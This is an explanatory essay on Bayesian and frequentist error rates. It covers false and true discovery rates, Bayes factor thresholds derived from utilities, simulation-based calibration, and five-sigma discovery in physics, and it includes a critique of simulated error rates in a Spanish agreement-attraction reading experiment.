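A frequentist can accept the theorem and still prefer a pessimistic prior for safety, so the dispute remains. But it is now a more specific dispute about how much protection against a background of 1 or 2 is worth a loss of 23 or 57 percentage points in the TDR. Reporting the error rates for several backgrounds, as in the table, lets readers decide for themselves.

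### Measuring the background

The conflict can disappear if the physicist measures the background separately. Suppose a control measurement, taken where there can be no signal, estimates the background with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting this estimate from y gives a difference with mean equal to the signal and variance 1.25. Claiming a discovery when the difference exceeds 1.84 gives a false claim rate of 5% and a power of 85%, whatever the background. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior on the background arrives at the same rule, because the control measurement then gives a normal posterior for the background with a standard deviation of 0.5.

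So the source of the prior N(0, 0.5²) matters. If the prior summarises a control measurement, the 5% is also a frequentist guarantee over repetitions of both measurements. If it is an expert's judgement, the 5% is only as reliable as that judgement.

In *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker compared ways of allowing for an uncertain background when counting events in particle physics and gamma-ray astronomy. They calculated p-values, not Bayes factors, but the uncertain background poses the same problem. In one of their examples, there are four events in the signal region and five in a control region that collects five times as much background, so the expected background in the signal region is about one event.

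Treating this estimate as exact gives a p-value of 1.9%. The standard frequentist method uses the total of nine events and calculates the probability that at least four would fall in the signal region if each had a one-in-six chance of doing so, which is 4.8%. A partly Bayesian method averages the p-value over the plausible backgrounds, and with a flat prior it gives exactly the same value. Cousins and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree in this setting.

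The agreement depends on using the exact distribution of the background. Many particle physicists replace it with a normal distribution, which changes the p-value in this example to 3.0%. The error can be much larger for more extreme results. With an expected background of 100 events and a control region of equal size, a claimed significance of five standard deviations was really 4.2, so false claims were nearly 50 times as common as the claimed significance implied.

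### Signals too weak to matter

The signal has had a fixed strength of 3 so far, but physicists often do not know how strong a signal would be. As with the coin, reporting the minimum power would not help, because power falls towards the false claim rate as the signal shrinks. With the cut-off at 1.84 and the background averaged over its prior, power is 85% for a signal of 3, 23% for a signal of 1 and 6.0% for a signal of 0.1. More data would raise the power for any particular signal, but some weaker signals would still have power close to the false claim rate. Betancourt concludes that a frequentist can generally calibrate discovery claims for only some of the effects allowed by the alternative hypothesis.

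One response is to stop treating very weak signals as discoveries. A region of practical equivalence is a range around zero, such as −0.5 to 0.5, within which an effect is too small to matter. H0 is then that the signal lies inside this region, and H1 is that it lies outside. A single continuous prior can cover both hypotheses. This would not work if H0 were that the signal is exactly zero, because a continuous prior gives any single value zero probability. The researcher claims a discovery when the posterior probability of the region falls below some limit.

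The simulation changes slightly. It draws the signal from the single prior and then sorts the data sets by whether the signal fell inside the region:

FDR ≈ (claims with the signal inside) / (data sets with the signal inside)

TDR ≈ (claims with the signal outside) / (data sets with the signal outside)

In one example, the signal has a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and the background and noise are the same as before. A discovery is claimed when the region has a posterior probability below 5%, which happens when y is above 2.71 or below −2.71. The FDR is 1.9% and the TDR is 29%. If the null were a signal of exactly zero, the same cut-offs would give an FDR of 1.5% and a TDR of 24%. Both rates are higher with the region because it moves weak signals from H1 to H0, where they are easier to mistake for discoveries than no signal at all.

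The region does not solve the problem of minimum power, because the two hypotheses still meet at its edge. Signals just below and just above 0.5 both lead to claims about 2.6% of the time, but the claims are false below 0.5 and true above it. To guarantee a useful minimum power, the researcher still has to specify a larger signal. Power is 60% for a signal of 3.

### Simulating very rare errors

Particle physicists usually demand far stronger evidence than any rule discussed so far requires. According to *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023), their standard for a discovery is a result five standard deviations, or five sigma, from what known physics predicts. Chance alone would produce such a deviation with probability about 3 in 10 million.

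The threshold is a convention, which *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) attributes to experience with uncertain backgrounds and with the large number of places where physicists look for signals. The physicist Rosenfeld once estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps in its graphs every year. At four sigma, about three of them would look like discoveries by chance each year, compared with about one every 35 years at five sigma.

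In the example, five sigma corresponds to a cut-off of 5.59 and a Bayes factor of about 18,000. With this cut-off, the rule would detect a signal of 3 only 1% of the time, and a TDR of 85% would require a signal of about 6.7.

Estimating such a small FDR by simulation takes many data sets. By the standard error formula for a proportion, a relative error of 10% requires about 100/p data sets when the probability p is small. An FDR of 5% therefore needs about 2,000 data sets, and five sigma needs roughly 350 million. If each data set took one second to simulate and analyse, the five-sigma simulation would take 11 years. Even showing that the FDR is below the five-sigma limit, without estimating it, would take over 10 million null data sets with no false claims.

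*Nested sampling for frequentist computation* (Fowlie, Hoof and Handley, 2021) proposes a faster method that approaches the rare results gradually. It starts with a few hundred or a thousand data sets simulated without a signal. At each step, it replaces the least extreme data set with a new, more extreme one. With m data sets, each step reduces the remaining probability by a factor of about e^(−1/m), so we can estimate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one from the number of steps needed to reach it. At five sigma, a relative error of 10% takes about 1,500 data sets and 23,000 steps. Each step may require many attempts, because sufficiently extreme data sets are hard to find.

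One test of the method used a simplified version of the search that found the Higgs boson, with 30 counts and an unknown amount of background. For a result of 6.5 sigma, the method needed about 3 million evaluations, whereas ordinary simulation would have needed about 100 billion for similar precision. This reduced computing time by a factor of about 31,000. The calculation used the best-fitting value of the background, not an average over a prior or a worst case.

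For a Bayes factor rule, it is even simpler to use the earlier shortcut: simulate only from H1 and add up 1/BF10 over the claims. In the five-sigma version of the example, about 12,500 data sets give a relative error of 10%. The shortcut requires accurate Bayes factors, and it estimates the FDR averaged over the prior rather than the false claim rate for a particular background.

Precision of this kind is of little use if the background model is wrong. Doubling the background's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubled the FDR at the 5% level, but the same mistake multiplies it by about 130 at five sigma. The effect is stronger still when uncertainty about the background outweighs the random noise. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) describes a five-sigma result whose background uncertainty is twice as large as assumed. The result is then only 2.5 sigma, and its p-value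 is about 20,000 times larger.

The same paper repeats Cousins's recommendation to calculate how much larger the background uncertainty would have to be to reduce a result to five sigma, and then to judge whether the uncertainty could plausibly have been underestimated by that much. In the example, a measurement of y = 7 is a 6.3-sigma result. It would drop to five sigma if the background's standard deviation were 0.98, about twice the assumed value.

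## A simulated reading-time experiment, its error rates and its utilities

Unlike the test of a mean and the physicist's search, most psychological experiments have no formula for the Bayes factor, because the participants differ in their general speed and in how strongly the experiment affects them. Schad and colleagues simulated 500 data sets from an experiment of this kind to check whether their software computes Bayes factors correctly, to estimate the error rates of several decision rules, and to search for the threshold with the highest utility.

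### The experiment and its priors

Fifteen people each respond twice in each of two conditions, which gives 60 response times. These could be the times people take to read a word in two kinds of sentence. The analysis uses the logarithms of the times because response times have a long right tail. A multilevel model gives each person their own speed and effect, which vary around the population averages. Under H1, the average effect differs from zero. Under H0, it is exactly zero, but individuals can still have effects in either direction.

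The main priors, all on the logarithmic scale, are:

- average response time: N(6, 0.5²), centred on 403 milliseconds
- average effect under H1: N(0, 1)
- standard deviations of the differences between people: the positive half of N(0, 1.5²)
- standard deviation of the remaining noise: the positive half of N(0, 0.5²)

The effect raises the logarithm of the reading time in one condition and lowers it by the same amount in the other. An effect of 1, which is one standard deviation of the prior, gives typical times of 148 milliseconds in one condition and 1,097 in the other. Effects this large are rare in psychology. But under these priors the effect also varies a lot from person to person, so an average over 15 people is imprecise. At the medians of the priors, the standard deviation of the possible effects is about 3.8 times the standard error of the estimated effect. This ratio was 3.5 in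 the test of a mean with 50 measurements, so the two designs should have similar error rates.

H0 and H1 had equal prior probabilities, and the simulation picked H0 245 times and H1 255 times.

Computing the Bayes factors is the hard part because the marginal likelihood averages over 36 unknown quantities, including a speed and an effect for each person. Schad and colleagues estimated it by bridge sampling. The software can calculate the height of the posterior distribution at any point except for an unknown constant factor, which is the marginal likelihood. Bridge sampling draws parameter values from the posterior, fits a simple distribution of known height to some of them, and estimates the constant by comparing the two heights at points drawn from each distribution. This takes many more draws than ordinary estimation and can still fail. For one null data set, the method did not converge,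 and the reported Bayes factor was a tiny negative number, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities.

### Checking the computed Bayes factors

Bridge sampling has no strong guarantee of accuracy, so Schad and colleagues tested it with simulation-based calibration (SBC). Their version compares a model's prior probability with its average posterior probability over data sets simulated from the priors. If the Bayes factors are right, the two probabilities must agree, just as an accurate forecaster's average probability of rain matches the share of rainy days.

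The prior probability of H1 was 50%, and its average posterior probability was 49.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.5% to 54.3%. A repeat of the analysis, run to see what a failure looks like, used a model that wrongly assumed the same effect for everyone. The average posterior probability of H1 rose to 58.6%. That model cannot represent people with unusual effects, so it tends to attribute their results to the population as a whole.

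Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation* (Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner, 2025) gives an example in which a single observation is either 0 or 1, and a 1 has a probability of 20% under the first model and 80% under the second. The correct posterior probabilities of the second model are 20% after a 0 and 80% after a 1. Any program whose two answers add up to 100% would produce the same average and pass, including one that swapped the correct answers. The average also generally failed to reveal large random errors in the Bayes factors.

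They recommend checking the posterior probabilities directly. For example, H1 should be true in 70% of the data sets for which its posterior probability is 70%. In their simulations, this check detected swapped models within a few dozen data sets. However, the simple average needed the fewest data sets to detect a Bayes factor that was always too large by the same factor. The bridge sampling software passed every available check on all the models they tested.

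An analysis can ignore much of the data and still give correct probabilities, as in the earlier example of a Bayes factor computed from only ten of the fifty measurements. The original form of SBC ranks the true parameter value among draws from the posterior, and over many data sets every rank should be equally common. Ranking the parameters alone does not reveal ignored data either. But Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood, can in principle expose any mismatch between the simulation and the analysis. Schad and Modrák (2024), in *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, call the comparison of averages "marginal SBC" to avoid confusion with SBC based on ranks.

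In Schad and Modrák's simulations of three common experimental designs, the bridge sampling software warned of a possibly unstable estimate in 20%, 3% and 37% of the data sets. Bayes factors without a warning were accurate, apart from one unclear result. Those with a warning could be biased, and in the third design they tended to favour H1 too strongly. Quadrupling the number of iterations hardly helped, since about a third of the data sets still produced warnings.

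A researcher can check the data sets with and without warnings separately, because a warning depends only on the data. But error rates estimated from the data sets without warnings apply only to experiments that produce no warning. In the third design, warnings were more common when H1 was true (46%) than when H0 was true (35%), so discarding the data sets with warnings also lowers the proportion in which H1 is true.

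A check over the whole prior can also miss errors that cancel out, when Bayes factors are too high for some kinds of data and too low for others. *Posterior SBC* (2025) proposes simulating from the posterior instead, which focuses the check on data like those observed.

### Error rates of three rules

The same simulations give the FDR and the TDR. The counts cover 498 data sets, because two of those from H1 are missing.

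| Rule | FDR | TDR |
|---|---|---|
| BF10 > 10 | 0% (0 of 245) | 48% (121 of 253) |
| H1 more probable than H0 | 9% (23 of 245) | 67% (170 of 253) |
| p < 0.05 in a frequentist mixed model | 3% | 59% |

(The preprint attaches the label "TDR" to 52% in one sentence, but this is the share of H1 data sets without strong evidence. The TDR is 48%.)

The second rule is equivalent to a threshold of 1, because the prior odds are even. A mixed model is the frequentist counterpart of the multilevel model. All six rates are within about three percentage points of the exact rates for the test of a mean, as one would expect given the similar precision of the two designs.

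The FDR of 0% needs the correction for runs without false claims. With 245 null data sets, the 95% upper bound is 3/245, or 1.2%. The true rate could well be around 0.5%, as in the test of a mean. At that rate, a run of this size would contain no false claims about 27% of the time.

Schad and colleagues also counted how often the Bayes factor strongly supported the null. BF10 was below 1/10 in 13% of the null data sets and in none of those from H1. The other 87% of null data sets gave no strong evidence either way. Evidence this strong for the null was impossible with 50 measurements in the test of a mean, but it is possible here because the prior on individual differences sometimes produces a group of people who all respond alike, which makes the average effect easy to measure precisely.

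### From error rates to an average utility

Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 removes 23 false discoveries and loses 49 true ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each outcome matters. Schad and colleagues assigned these utilities for illustration:

| | Claim a discovery | Make no claim |
|---|---|---|
| H0 is true | −50 | 5 |
| H1 is true | 10 | −5 |

The average utility of a rule weights each outcome by how often it occurs. Write U_TD for the utility of a true discovery, U_MD for a missed discovery, U_FD for a false discovery and U_CS for correct silence. Then

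average utility = P(H1)·[TDR·U_TD + (1 − TDR)·U_MD] + P(H0)·[FDR·U_FD + (1 − FDR)·U_CS]

With these utilities and even prior odds, the formula simplifies to

average utility = 7.5·TDR − 27.5·FDR

Never claiming anything gives an average of 0, always claiming a discovery gives −20, and always being right gives 7.5.

Schad and colleagues averaged over the simulated data sets directly. For the rule that chooses the more probable hypothesis, the counts give

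(23·(−50) + 222·5 + 170·10 + 83·(−5)) / 498 = 1245/498 = 2.50

and for the threshold of 10 they give

(0·(−50) + 245·5 + 121·10 + 132·(−5)) / 498 = 1775/498 = 3.56

The simplified formula gives 2.46 and 3.59 instead, because it weights the hypotheses equally, while the simulation happened to contain slightly more data sets from H1.

For the rule p < 0.05, the formula gives 3.60, about the same as for the threshold of 10. This is probably too high, because the rule is meant to have a false claim rate of 5%, and an estimate of 3% from 245 data sets is compatible with that. At a rate of 5%, the average would be 3.05.

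### The exact best threshold

The best threshold follows from the utilities and the prior odds, without any simulation. Suppose that the data are in and that H1 now has probability p. Claiming a discovery has an expected utility of 10p − 50(1 − p), and making no claim has one of −5p + 5(1 − p). The claim is better when

15p > 55(1 − p)

that is, when the posterior odds exceed 55/15. The 55 is the difference between correct silence and a false discovery, and the 15 is the difference between a true and a missed discovery. Dividing by the prior odds turns this into a threshold for the Bayes factor:

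k = [(U_CS − U_FD) / (U_TD − U_MD)] · [P(H0) / P(H1)]

At even prior odds, k = 55/15 ≈ 3.67. If only one hypothesis in ten were true, k would be 33. No other rule based on the same data can have a higher average utility, because this rule makes the better choice for every possible data set.

In the test of a mean, the exact rates give average utilities of 2.29, 3.40 and 3.21 at thresholds of 1, 3.67 and 10. Under the formula, choosing the more probable hypothesis is best only when a wrong decision loses the same amount of utility under both hypotheses, so that the first ratio is 1.

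### Why the search found 7

Schad and colleagues searched for the best threshold by trying different values on the simulated data sets. Average utility was highest at a threshold of 7, nearly twice the exact answer. At that threshold, the FDR rounded to 0% and the TDR was 52%.

Chance alone could easily produce this difference. As the threshold falls, the estimated average moves in steps. Each additional false claim lowers it by 55/498, or 0.11, and each additional true discovery raises it by 0.03. The peak therefore tends to be just above one of the few large Bayes factors from the null data sets. In the test of a mean, one would expect only about four of 245 null data sets to have a Bayes factor above 3.67, and two above 7.

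The true curve is also nearly flat in this region. In the test of a mean, a threshold of 7 has an average utility of 3.31, only 0.09 below the maximum, so using it loses little. With 498 data sets, the estimated difference in utility between thresholds of 7 and 3.67 has a standard error of 0.20, so about three in ten such simulations would rank 7 above 3.67. Making the difference twice its standard error would take about 9,400 data sets. Schad and colleagues note that the curve would become smooth with more simulations.

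The earlier shortcut, which estimates the FDR by adding up 1/BF10 over the claims from H1, removes the problem. Each claim then contributes 7.5 − 27.5/BF10 to the total utility before the division. This contribution is positive exactly when BF10 exceeds 3.67, so with accurate Bayes factors no other threshold can give a higher estimated utility, however few data sets the search uses.

### What a search can still add

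The formula assumes that the Bayes factors are correct. If a programming error multiplied all of them by 7.4, the best threshold for the faulty values would be about 27, and a long enough search would find it. The decisions would then be right, but the published Bayes factors would still be wrong, so the search cannot replace SBC.

The same applies to a Bayes factor with an unsuitable prior. In the test of a mean, suppose the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 but the software's default prior has one of 2. The best threshold for the default Bayes factor is then 1.15, and using a threshold of 3.67 would reduce the average utility from 3.40 to 3.19. A search is also useful when the choice is limited, for example when a journal accepts only thresholds of 3 or 10, or when the researcher wants to compare a Bayes factor rule with a p-value.

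Average utility is probably most useful for choosing a design. Schad and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen threshold may compensate for limitations of the experimental design. In the test of a mean with 50 measurements, moving from a threshold of 10 to the best one adds 0.19 to the average utility. Doubling the sample to 100 measurements adds 0.94, and doubling it again adds 0.77. If each added measurement subtracts 0.01 from the utility, the first doubling subtracts 0.5 and is worthwhile, but the second subtracts 1 and is not.

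### Where the utilities come from

The utilities in this example are invented and can't be determined from the data. Schad and colleagues say that such numbers seem rather arbitrary for basic research. Earlier in the same paper they use a different set, with 1 for a true discovery, −0.5 for a missed one, −1.5 for a false one and 0.5 for correctly claiming no discovery, which makes the best threshold 1.33. In the test of a mean, lowering the threshold from 3.67 to 1.33 would raise the FDR from 1.8% to 6.4% and the TDR from 52% to 61%.

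They reply that the conventional thresholds are also arbitrary and imply utilities too. At even prior odds, a threshold of 10 is best for someone who thinks a false discovery is ten times as bad as a missed one. If only one hypothesis in ten is true, the same threshold is best for someone who thinks the two errors are almost equally bad, with a ratio of 1.1. A field that uses 10 for every question therefore applies different values to questions with different prior odds.

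This is a good argument against treating conventions as neutral, but it does not show where better numbers could come from. Schad and colleagues suggest that research communities could agree on utilities, which journal editors could then use to set stricter or more lenient standards for publication. Schad and colleagues know of no established way to find these numbers, such as by measuring the harm done by a false published result. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) argues more generally that statisticians have spent far less effort on loss functions than on probability distributions.

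The four utilities do not need to be precise, however, because they affect the decision only through one ratio, and a rough range for that ratio is often enough. Suppose a researcher with even prior odds can say only that a false discovery is between 3 and 20 times as bad as a missed one. A Bayes factor above 20 then justifies a claim and one below 3 does not, whatever the exact ratio. In the test of a mean with 50 measurements, only about 7% of data sets give a Bayes factor between 3 and 20.

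A more serious limitation is that the table gives every true discovery the same value, so missing an effect of one millisecond loses as much utility as missing one of a hundred milliseconds. If the value depends on the size of the effect, the decision may depend on the whole posterior distribution of the effect as well as on the probability that it exists. Schultzberg and Frånberg prove that the best rule is a Bayes factor threshold for a wide class of loss functions when H1 contains a single effect size, but they note that the argument can fail when H1 covers a continuous range of effects.

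Researchers who report only the Bayes factor don't have to choose utilities, and Schad and colleagues write that without useful utilities we probably shouldn't try to make decisions. With even prior odds and a Bayes factor of 6, a reader whose cost ratio is 3.67 would accept the effect, but one whose ratio is 10 would not. People still have to decide what to publish and which results to build on, but they may know their own costs better than the researcher does.

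Error rates are useful for planning even if nobody intends to apply the threshold. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) treats the share of simulated studies with a Bayes factor above 3 as a convenient substitute for power. It advises against using 3 as a strict rule and recommends looking at the whole distribution of Bayes factors.

### Staying undecided

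So far, "no claim" has covered both a conclusion that there is no effect and a lack of evidence. A third decision separates them. According to *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously* (2018), the statistician Jerzy Neyman briefly described tests of this kind in 1976, with the options of rejecting the null, accepting it or remaining in doubt. The utility table then needs a third column. Suppose that remaining undecided has a utility of 0 and that the other values stay the same:

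| | Claim an effect | Stay undecided | Claim there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 is true | −50 | 0 | 5 |
| H1 is true | 10 | 0 | −5 |

A claim of an effect gains 10 if it is right and loses 50 if it is wrong, so it is better than staying undecided when the posterior odds of an effect exceed 5. A claim of no effect gains 5 if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, so it is better than staying undecided when H0 is more probable than H1. At even prior odds, the best rule is to claim an effect if BF10 is above 5, claim no effect if it is below 1, and otherwise stay undecided. In the test of a mean, this rule raises the average utility from 3.40 to 3.56.

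The counts from the reading-time simulation can be used to compare three rules under which researchers claim an effect when the Bayes factor is above 10, but they do not include a threshold of 5.

| When the rule claims there is no effect | H0 true: effect / undecided / no effect | H1 true: effect / undecided / no effect | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF10 of 10 or less | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 0% / 52% | 3.56 |
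| BF10 < 1 | 0% / 9% / 91% | 48% / 19% / 33% | 3.83 |
| BF10 < 1/10 | 0% / 87% / 13% | 48% / 52% / 0% | about 2.75 |

The symmetric thresholds of 10 and 1/10 perform worst here. They avoid false claims of no effect, which carry only a small penalty under these utilities, but miss most of the correct ones. Each hypothesis now has three possible outcomes, so a full description of a rule requires four rates, as the table shows, rather than just an FDR and a TDR.

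*Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* (2025) derives the loss above which staying undecided is never the best decision, for the case where that loss is the same under both hypotheses. Each loss is the shortfall in utility from the right decision, which is 55 for a false claim of an effect and 15 for a false claim of no effect. The two claims have the same expected loss, 55·15/70 or 11.8, when H1 has a probability of 55/70, or 79%. At any other probability, one of the claims has a smaller expected loss, so a claim is always better than staying undecided if the loss from staying undecided is more than 11.8.

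*Familial inference* (2022) assigns a loss of 20 to either wrong claim and a loss of 1 to staying undecided. These losses lead to a claim only when one hypothesis has a posterior probability above 95%, a rule the paper compares to a frequentist test at the 5% level. The frequentist test limits how often a true null hypothesis is rejected, whereas the 95% posterior cut-off keeps the proportion of claims that are false below 5%, provided that the priors are right. At even prior odds, this cut-off corresponds to a Bayes factor of 19, and in the test of a mean its FDR would be only 0.25%.

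Cut-offs on posterior probabilities can also lead to logically inconsistent conclusions, as Stern, Esteves and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Logically-consistent hypothesis testing and the hexagon of oppositions*. Suppose two independent effects each have a posterior probability of 96%. With a 95% cut-off, the researcher claims that each effect exists but stays undecided about whether both do, because the probability of both is only about 92%.

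A utility of −5 may be too mild for a false claim of no effect. That value originally applied to a researcher who missed an effect by saying nothing. Announcing that the effect does not exist could do more harm, for instance if others then stop looking for it. If the utility were −25, the posterior odds for the null would have to exceed 5 to 1 before the researcher claimed no effect. In the test of a mean with even prior odds, 50 measurements can never raise the odds for the null above 3.7 to 1, so the researcher could only claim an effect or stay undecided.

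## An experiment on sentence reading in Spanish, where the design could hardly find the effect

Schad and colleagues also applied their method to real data from an experiment on how people read Spanish sentences. The Bayes factor was high enough for a discovery claim, but they estimated from simulations a 43% chance that such a claim would be false. The very low true discovery rate (TDR) behind this estimate points to a real weakness in the design, but the 43% itself is probably wrong, because exact Bayes factors could not produce it.

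### Agreement attraction

"The key to the cabinet are in the kitchen" is ungrammatical because the verb should agree with "key". "The key to the cabinets are in the kitchen" is just as ungrammatical, but it sounds better to most people, and they tend to read "are" faster. Linguists call this agreement attraction. One explanation is that the plural noun close to the verb creates an illusion of grammaticality. In a computational model of sentence processing, this happens because the reader searches working memory for a plural subject at the verb and sometimes retrieves "cabinets".

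Lago, Shalom and colleagues published the Spanish experiment in 2015. The data come from 32 people who read sentences at their own pace, one word at a time, while a computer recorded how long they spent on each word. As in the simulated experiment, H1 is that there is an average difference in reading time, here at the verb, and H0 is that there is none. The effect can now vary between sentences as well as between readers.

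Psycholinguists generally regard agreement attraction as a robust effect, so it is a useful test case because a good method should be able to detect it.

### A prior from earlier experiments

A 2017 meta-analysis by Jäger, Engelmann and Vasishth estimated the difference at −22 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from −36 to −9. The minus sign means that people read the verb faster after a plural noun. To use this as a prior, Schad and colleagues had to convert it to the logarithmic scale of their model. As in the simulated experiment, an effect of b on that scale corresponds to a difference of

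exp(6 + b) − exp(6 − b) milliseconds

where exp(6), or 403 milliseconds, is a typical reading time. A difference of −22 milliseconds requires b = −0.027. After rounding, the prior was N(−0.03, 0.009²).

The priors on effects in the earlier simulation and in the test of a mean were centred on zero. Here the prior's centre is more than three standard deviations from zero, so the Bayes factor compares no effect with an effect of roughly the size that earlier studies found.

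The analysis uses the data from Lago and colleagues twice, because the meta-analysis behind the prior already included them. Schad and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and accept it because they only want to illustrate the method. The estimate of 22 milliseconds may also be too large, because most experiments on agreement attraction had very low power, and small experiments are more likely to be published if they overestimate the effect. A wider prior would offer some protection, but the prior here is as precise as the meta-analytic estimate.

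### A Bayes factor of 6.5

The Bayes factor in favour of an effect was about 6.5, which is moderate evidence on Jeffreys's scale. Four separate runs gave values between 6.4 and 6.6, so random error in the computation hardly matters for these data.

The choice of prior matters much more. Schad and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten priors centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.4. The Bayes factor was highest at a standard deviation of 0.03, where it was still below 3. With the utilities from the earlier simulation and even prior odds, the exact best threshold is 3.67. A researcher would therefore claim a discovery with the prior from the meta-analysis but not with any of the other ten.

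The Bayes factor would also vary if someone repeated the experiment. In 50 repetitions simulated from the fitted model, it ranged from below 1/3 to above 10. The 95% credible interval for the effect, the range that contains it with 95% posterior probability, excluded zero every time. This result is less informative because the prior's own 95% interval, from about −0.048 to −0.012, already excludes zero. Schad and colleagues warn against treating such intervals as evidence that an effect exists, a mistake that two of them say they made in earlier papers.

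### The simulated error rates

To find the error rates, Schad and colleagues simulated 500 data sets with the same design, giving H0 and H1 equal prior probabilities. Using the same utilities as before, they found a best threshold of 5. The observed Bayes factor was 6.5, so the decision under this rule was to claim a discovery.

At this threshold, however, the false discovery rate (FDR) was 3% and the TDR was 4%. The rule would miss 96% of real effects, and a claim was almost as likely without an effect as with one. With even prior odds, the proportion of claims that are false comes to

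3 / (3 + 4) = 43%

The prior gives very little probability to tiny effects, so the low TDR must come from noise. The priors on the variation between readers, between sentences and between individual reading times were vague, so the simulated data were often very noisy. The simulated difference between the two kinds of sentence was commonly as large as about 500 milliseconds in either direction. Thirty-two readers are too few to find an effect of 22 milliseconds in that much noise. On average, the posterior probability of the correct hypothesis was only 54%, up from a prior probability of 50%.

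Anyone who ran this simulation before the experiment would have had good reason to change the design, or at least to find out how noisy reading times are.

### Why the 43% is probably wrong

The following check is not in the paper. It uses figures from the 2021 preprint, which may differ from the version *Psychological Methods* published in 2022.

With exact Bayes factors and even prior odds, the proportion of false claims cannot exceed 1/(1 + k), or 17% at a threshold of k = 5. For the observed value of 6.5, the probability that the null is true is 1/7.5, or 13%. The two error rates conflict in the same way, since a TDR of 4% at a threshold of 5 allows an FDR of at most 0.8%.

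Chance is unlikely to explain so many false claims. With about 250 data sets from each hypothesis, the reported rates correspond to seven or eight false claims and about ten true ones. If each of 17 claims had a one-in-six chance of being false, about three would be false on average. Seven or more would be false about 1.5% of the time, and eight or more about 0.3%.

The utilities do not fit either. With the reported rates, the average utility is

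7.5 × 0.04 − 27.5 × 0.03 = −0.5

Never claiming anything gives an average of 0, so a search that included very high thresholds should have returned one of those instead of 5. Rounding cannot explain the negative average, because it stays negative for all rates that round to 3% and 4%. Perhaps the search covered only low thresholds, but even then exact Bayes factors should give a positive average at 5.

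Schad and colleagues also report that some individual data sets had posterior probabilities close to 0 or 1, almost regardless of which hypothesis was true, and they call this apparent support an illusion. This suggests a further problem, because if the probabilities are correct, strong support can be rare in a weak experiment but should not be illusory.

Schad and colleagues recommend caution about the discovery claim because of the error rates. But if the Bayes factor is exact and the priors are right, the probability of error given the data is 13% whether the TDR was 4% or 90%, because the Bayes factor already reflects the noise. One better reason for caution is that the Bayes factor falls below 3 when the prior is centred on zero.

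### What may have gone wrong

A few badly wrong Bayes factors could explain much of the discrepancy. Later simulations by Schad and Modrák show how this can happen. One of their designs resembles the Spanish experiment, with two conditions, 42 readers and 16 sentences. The software warned of an unstable estimate in 3% of those simulations, and the remaining Bayes factors were accurate.

Three percent of 500 data sets would be 15. If half of these had Bayes factors above 5 for no good reason, they would add seven or eight claims, about half of them false. That would account for roughly half of the false claims that Schad and colleagues found.

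Schad and Modrák's most complex design produced far more warnings. Among Bayes factors with a warning, the average posterior probability of H1 was too high when its prior probability was 20%, and too low when they raised the prior to 80%. So the software did not consistently favour one hypothesis. Its estimates were so noisy that they gave little information about which model was true, and this pulled the average posterior probability towards 50%.

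In another of their designs, the warnings came from data sets with unusually little random noise or almost no variation between people. Vague priors on these quantities produce some such data sets as well as the very noisy ones. This could explain why the computation was stable for the real data but may have failed for some of the simulated data sets.

Schad and Modrák advise against reporting a Bayes factor that comes with a warning. They suggest rewriting the model in an equivalent form that is easier to compute, or using another method after checking its accuracy. Schad, Nicenboim and Vasishth also found in 2024 that averaging the data before the analysis can bias the conclusions of multilevel models.

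A few wild estimates are a more likely explanation than a mismatch between the simulated data and the priors in the analysis, though the evidence is far from conclusive. A mismatch could also explain the result, because an FDR of 3% is well within the general limit of 1/k, here 20%, and effects smaller than the analysis assumes would pull the TDR down towards the FDR, as in the test of a mean. But the average posterior probability of H1 was 46% when H1 was false and 54% when it was true, so the Bayes factors did respond to the effects.

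Schad and colleagues did run simulation-based calibration (SBC) on these data sets. The average posterior probability of H1 was 50.3% (95% confidence interval 46.0% to 54.7%), close to the correct 50%. But this check could easily miss 15 bad estimates, because even if all 15 had moved from 50% to 100%, the average would have risen by only 1.5 percentage points.

Comparing each posterior probability with how often H1 is true, as Modrák and colleagues recommend, would be more informative. The error rates already provide a crude version of this check. Every claim had a posterior probability above 83%, but H1 was true for only about 57% of the claims. Schad and colleagues have made their code public, so someone could settle the question by rerunning the simulation and examining the roughly 17 data sets that led to claims.

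### The same design with realistic noise

Schad and colleagues then repeated the simulation with priors taken from the model they had fitted to the Spanish data. These priors describe readers and sentences much like the real ones, with far less noise than the vague priors allowed.

| Priors | Observed BF10 | Threshold | FDR | TDR | Claims that are false, at even prior odds | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
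| Meta-analysis for the effect, vague for the noise | 6.5 | 5 | 3% | 4% | 43% | −0.5 |
| Fitted to the Spanish data | 6.7 | 4 | 5% | 45% | 10% | 2.0 |

(The average utilities are calculated from the rounded rates.)

The second row is consistent with the limits. A threshold of 4 allows up to 20% of claims to be false and is close to the exact optimum of 3.67.

Schad and colleagues stress that nobody should analyse data this way in practice, because using the same data to shape the prior and to test it gives H1 an unfair advantage. Here the Bayes factor rose only from 6.5 to 6.7, since the fitted effect of −0.028 was almost the same as the original prior's −0.03. With a vague original prior, the increase could have been large.

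Using the fitted values to plan a new experiment is fine, because the posterior from one experiment is a reasonable prior for the next if the readers and sentences are similar. So 45% is a fair estimate of the TDR for a repetition of the Spanish experiment, provided that the effect really is about 23 milliseconds. The design was weak, but the 4% from the first simulation overstates the weakness because it assumes that the noise level is almost unknown.

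We can roughly calculate how many readers would have been enough. The published estimates imply that the standard error of the effect, from the data alone, was about 14 milliseconds. If we treat this standard error as known and the estimate as normally distributed, the formulas for a test of a mean give an FDR of 4% and a TDR of 47% at a threshold of 4, close to the simulated 5% and 45%. The table assumes that the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readers, which is slightly optimistic because the number of sentences stays the same.

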